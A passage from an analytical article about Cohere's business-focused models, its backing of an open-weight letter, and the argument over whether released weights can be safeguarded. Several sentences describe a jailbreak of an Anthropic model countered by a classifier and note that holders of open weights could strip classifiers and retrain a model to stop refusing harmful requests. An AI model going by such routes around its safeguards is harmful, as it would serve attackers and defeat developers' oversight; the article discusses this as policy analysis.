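Control over a model is of little use to customers if the model can't do the work they need. Cohere has aimed its models at ordinary business tasks. According to BetaKit, its customers want the model to file expenses and summarise contracts rather than do abstract mathematics. Cohere trains its models in simulated companies, with invented emails and internal software. Frosst says the company has spent "orders of magnitude less" on training than some competitors.

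Summarising a CV is much more like summarising a contract than proving a theorem, so Command A+ would probably suit the recruiting assistant. An employer could check by running its 200 test CVs through the model.

The gap with the most expensive models probably matters most in long programming jobs, difficult research and finding security holes. A model designed to run on two GPUs is unlikely to match Fable 5 at these tasks. Samuel Weinbach, who will become Cohere's chief research officer after the merger, said on stage in September that the combined company can be a true rival to OpenAI and Anthropic. But the Canadian government justified its investment partly by saying that Cohere could now develop "far more advanced models", which implies that its present ones could be much better.

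Leicht also argues that countries without a leading AI industry depend on foreign companies for the best defences against AI-powered attacks. A Canadian bank might run its customer service on Command A+ and still need an American model to find holes in its software before criminals do. Cohere would be a weak fallback for Mythos 5 for that work.

Cohere also isn't the only alternative. Mistral publishes models and lets customers run them on their own hardware. Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Kimi have become very popular, and Kimi K2.7 was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. A downloaded Chinese model meets Pelosi's test as well as a downloaded Canadian one, because the developer can't turn off somebody else's copy. A company may still have good reasons to prefer Cohere, including government bans on Chinese technology or worries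 about what went into a Chinese model's training, but these concern trust and the law more than the off switch.

### Weights that nobody can recall

In July 2026 Cohere signed an open letter supporting open-weight models, which Nvidia's Jensen Huang had shared. "This tech needs to be controlled by the people who use it," Frosst wrote. The letter had 25 signatories at first, including Meta, Microsoft and Palantir, and more than 50 by the time Cohere joined. Cohere was the only signatory headquartered in Canada. BetaKit reports that OpenAI and Google also signed, leaving Anthropic as the one major exception.

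Signing the letter didn't oblige OpenAI or Meta to publish anything, and Hemmadi had written in May that both were becoming more secretive about their models. The companies also had commercial reasons for their positions. Nvidia sells chips to those who run their own models, Cohere sells them software and support, and Anthropic sells access to models that customers can't run themselves.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but he disagreed about safeguards because a developer can't take back weights once people have downloaded them. Anthropic could respond to the Amazon jailbreak by adding a new classifier for every user because all requests to Fable 5 passed through computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. If Fable 5 had been open-weight, Anthropic could have published a safer version, but attackers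 would have kept the old one. They could also have removed the classifier from their own copies and trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

So the feature that stops a provider from turning off an employer's model also stops it from turning off a criminal's. Under Pelosi's test, only the user should be able to turn the model off, and the test doesn't distinguish between users.

Defenders of open weights can reply that the harm depends on what a model adds to the tools criminals already have. If Command A+ is no better at breaking into networks than models anyone can download today, withholding it would inconvenience hospitals and banks but hardly slow attackers. This is a strong argument for releasing a modest model, but it gets weaker as models improve, and Cohere is raising billions of dollars to improve its own. Because a release is permanent, the developer also has to allow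 for dangerous uses that nobody has discovered yet.

Frosst thinks a model is safe when it follows the instructions of whoever deploys it, and that developers shouldn't build fixed norms into it. A private business might block hacking abilities, while a national security agency might need them to test its own systems. This approach works well when Cohere has chosen the customer, but badly for a public download, where the person writing the instructions may be the attacker. Frosst is also sceptical of the more extreme dangers, such as machines escaping from their servers, but the objection to open weights doesn't depend on those. Gomez himself wrote in September that cyber offence "is getting cheaper faster than defenses are getting better".

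Gomez mainly objects to who makes the rules. In the same essay he called the largest American labs' proposals for shared safety standards a cartel, and compared them to the arrangement that left three credit-rating agencies judging American bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. He may be right that a few companies shouldn't write rules for their competitors, but a fairer rule-maker would still have to decide when a model is too dangerous to publish.

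Private deployment of a closed model avoids some of this conflict. Cohere could install a powerful model at a bank or a defence ministry without letting everyone else download it. The customer could keep it running whatever Cohere or the US government did, but only if its contract let it keep the weights. Cohere would need to choose its customers carefully, because it couldn't see what they did with the model or turn it off if they misused it.
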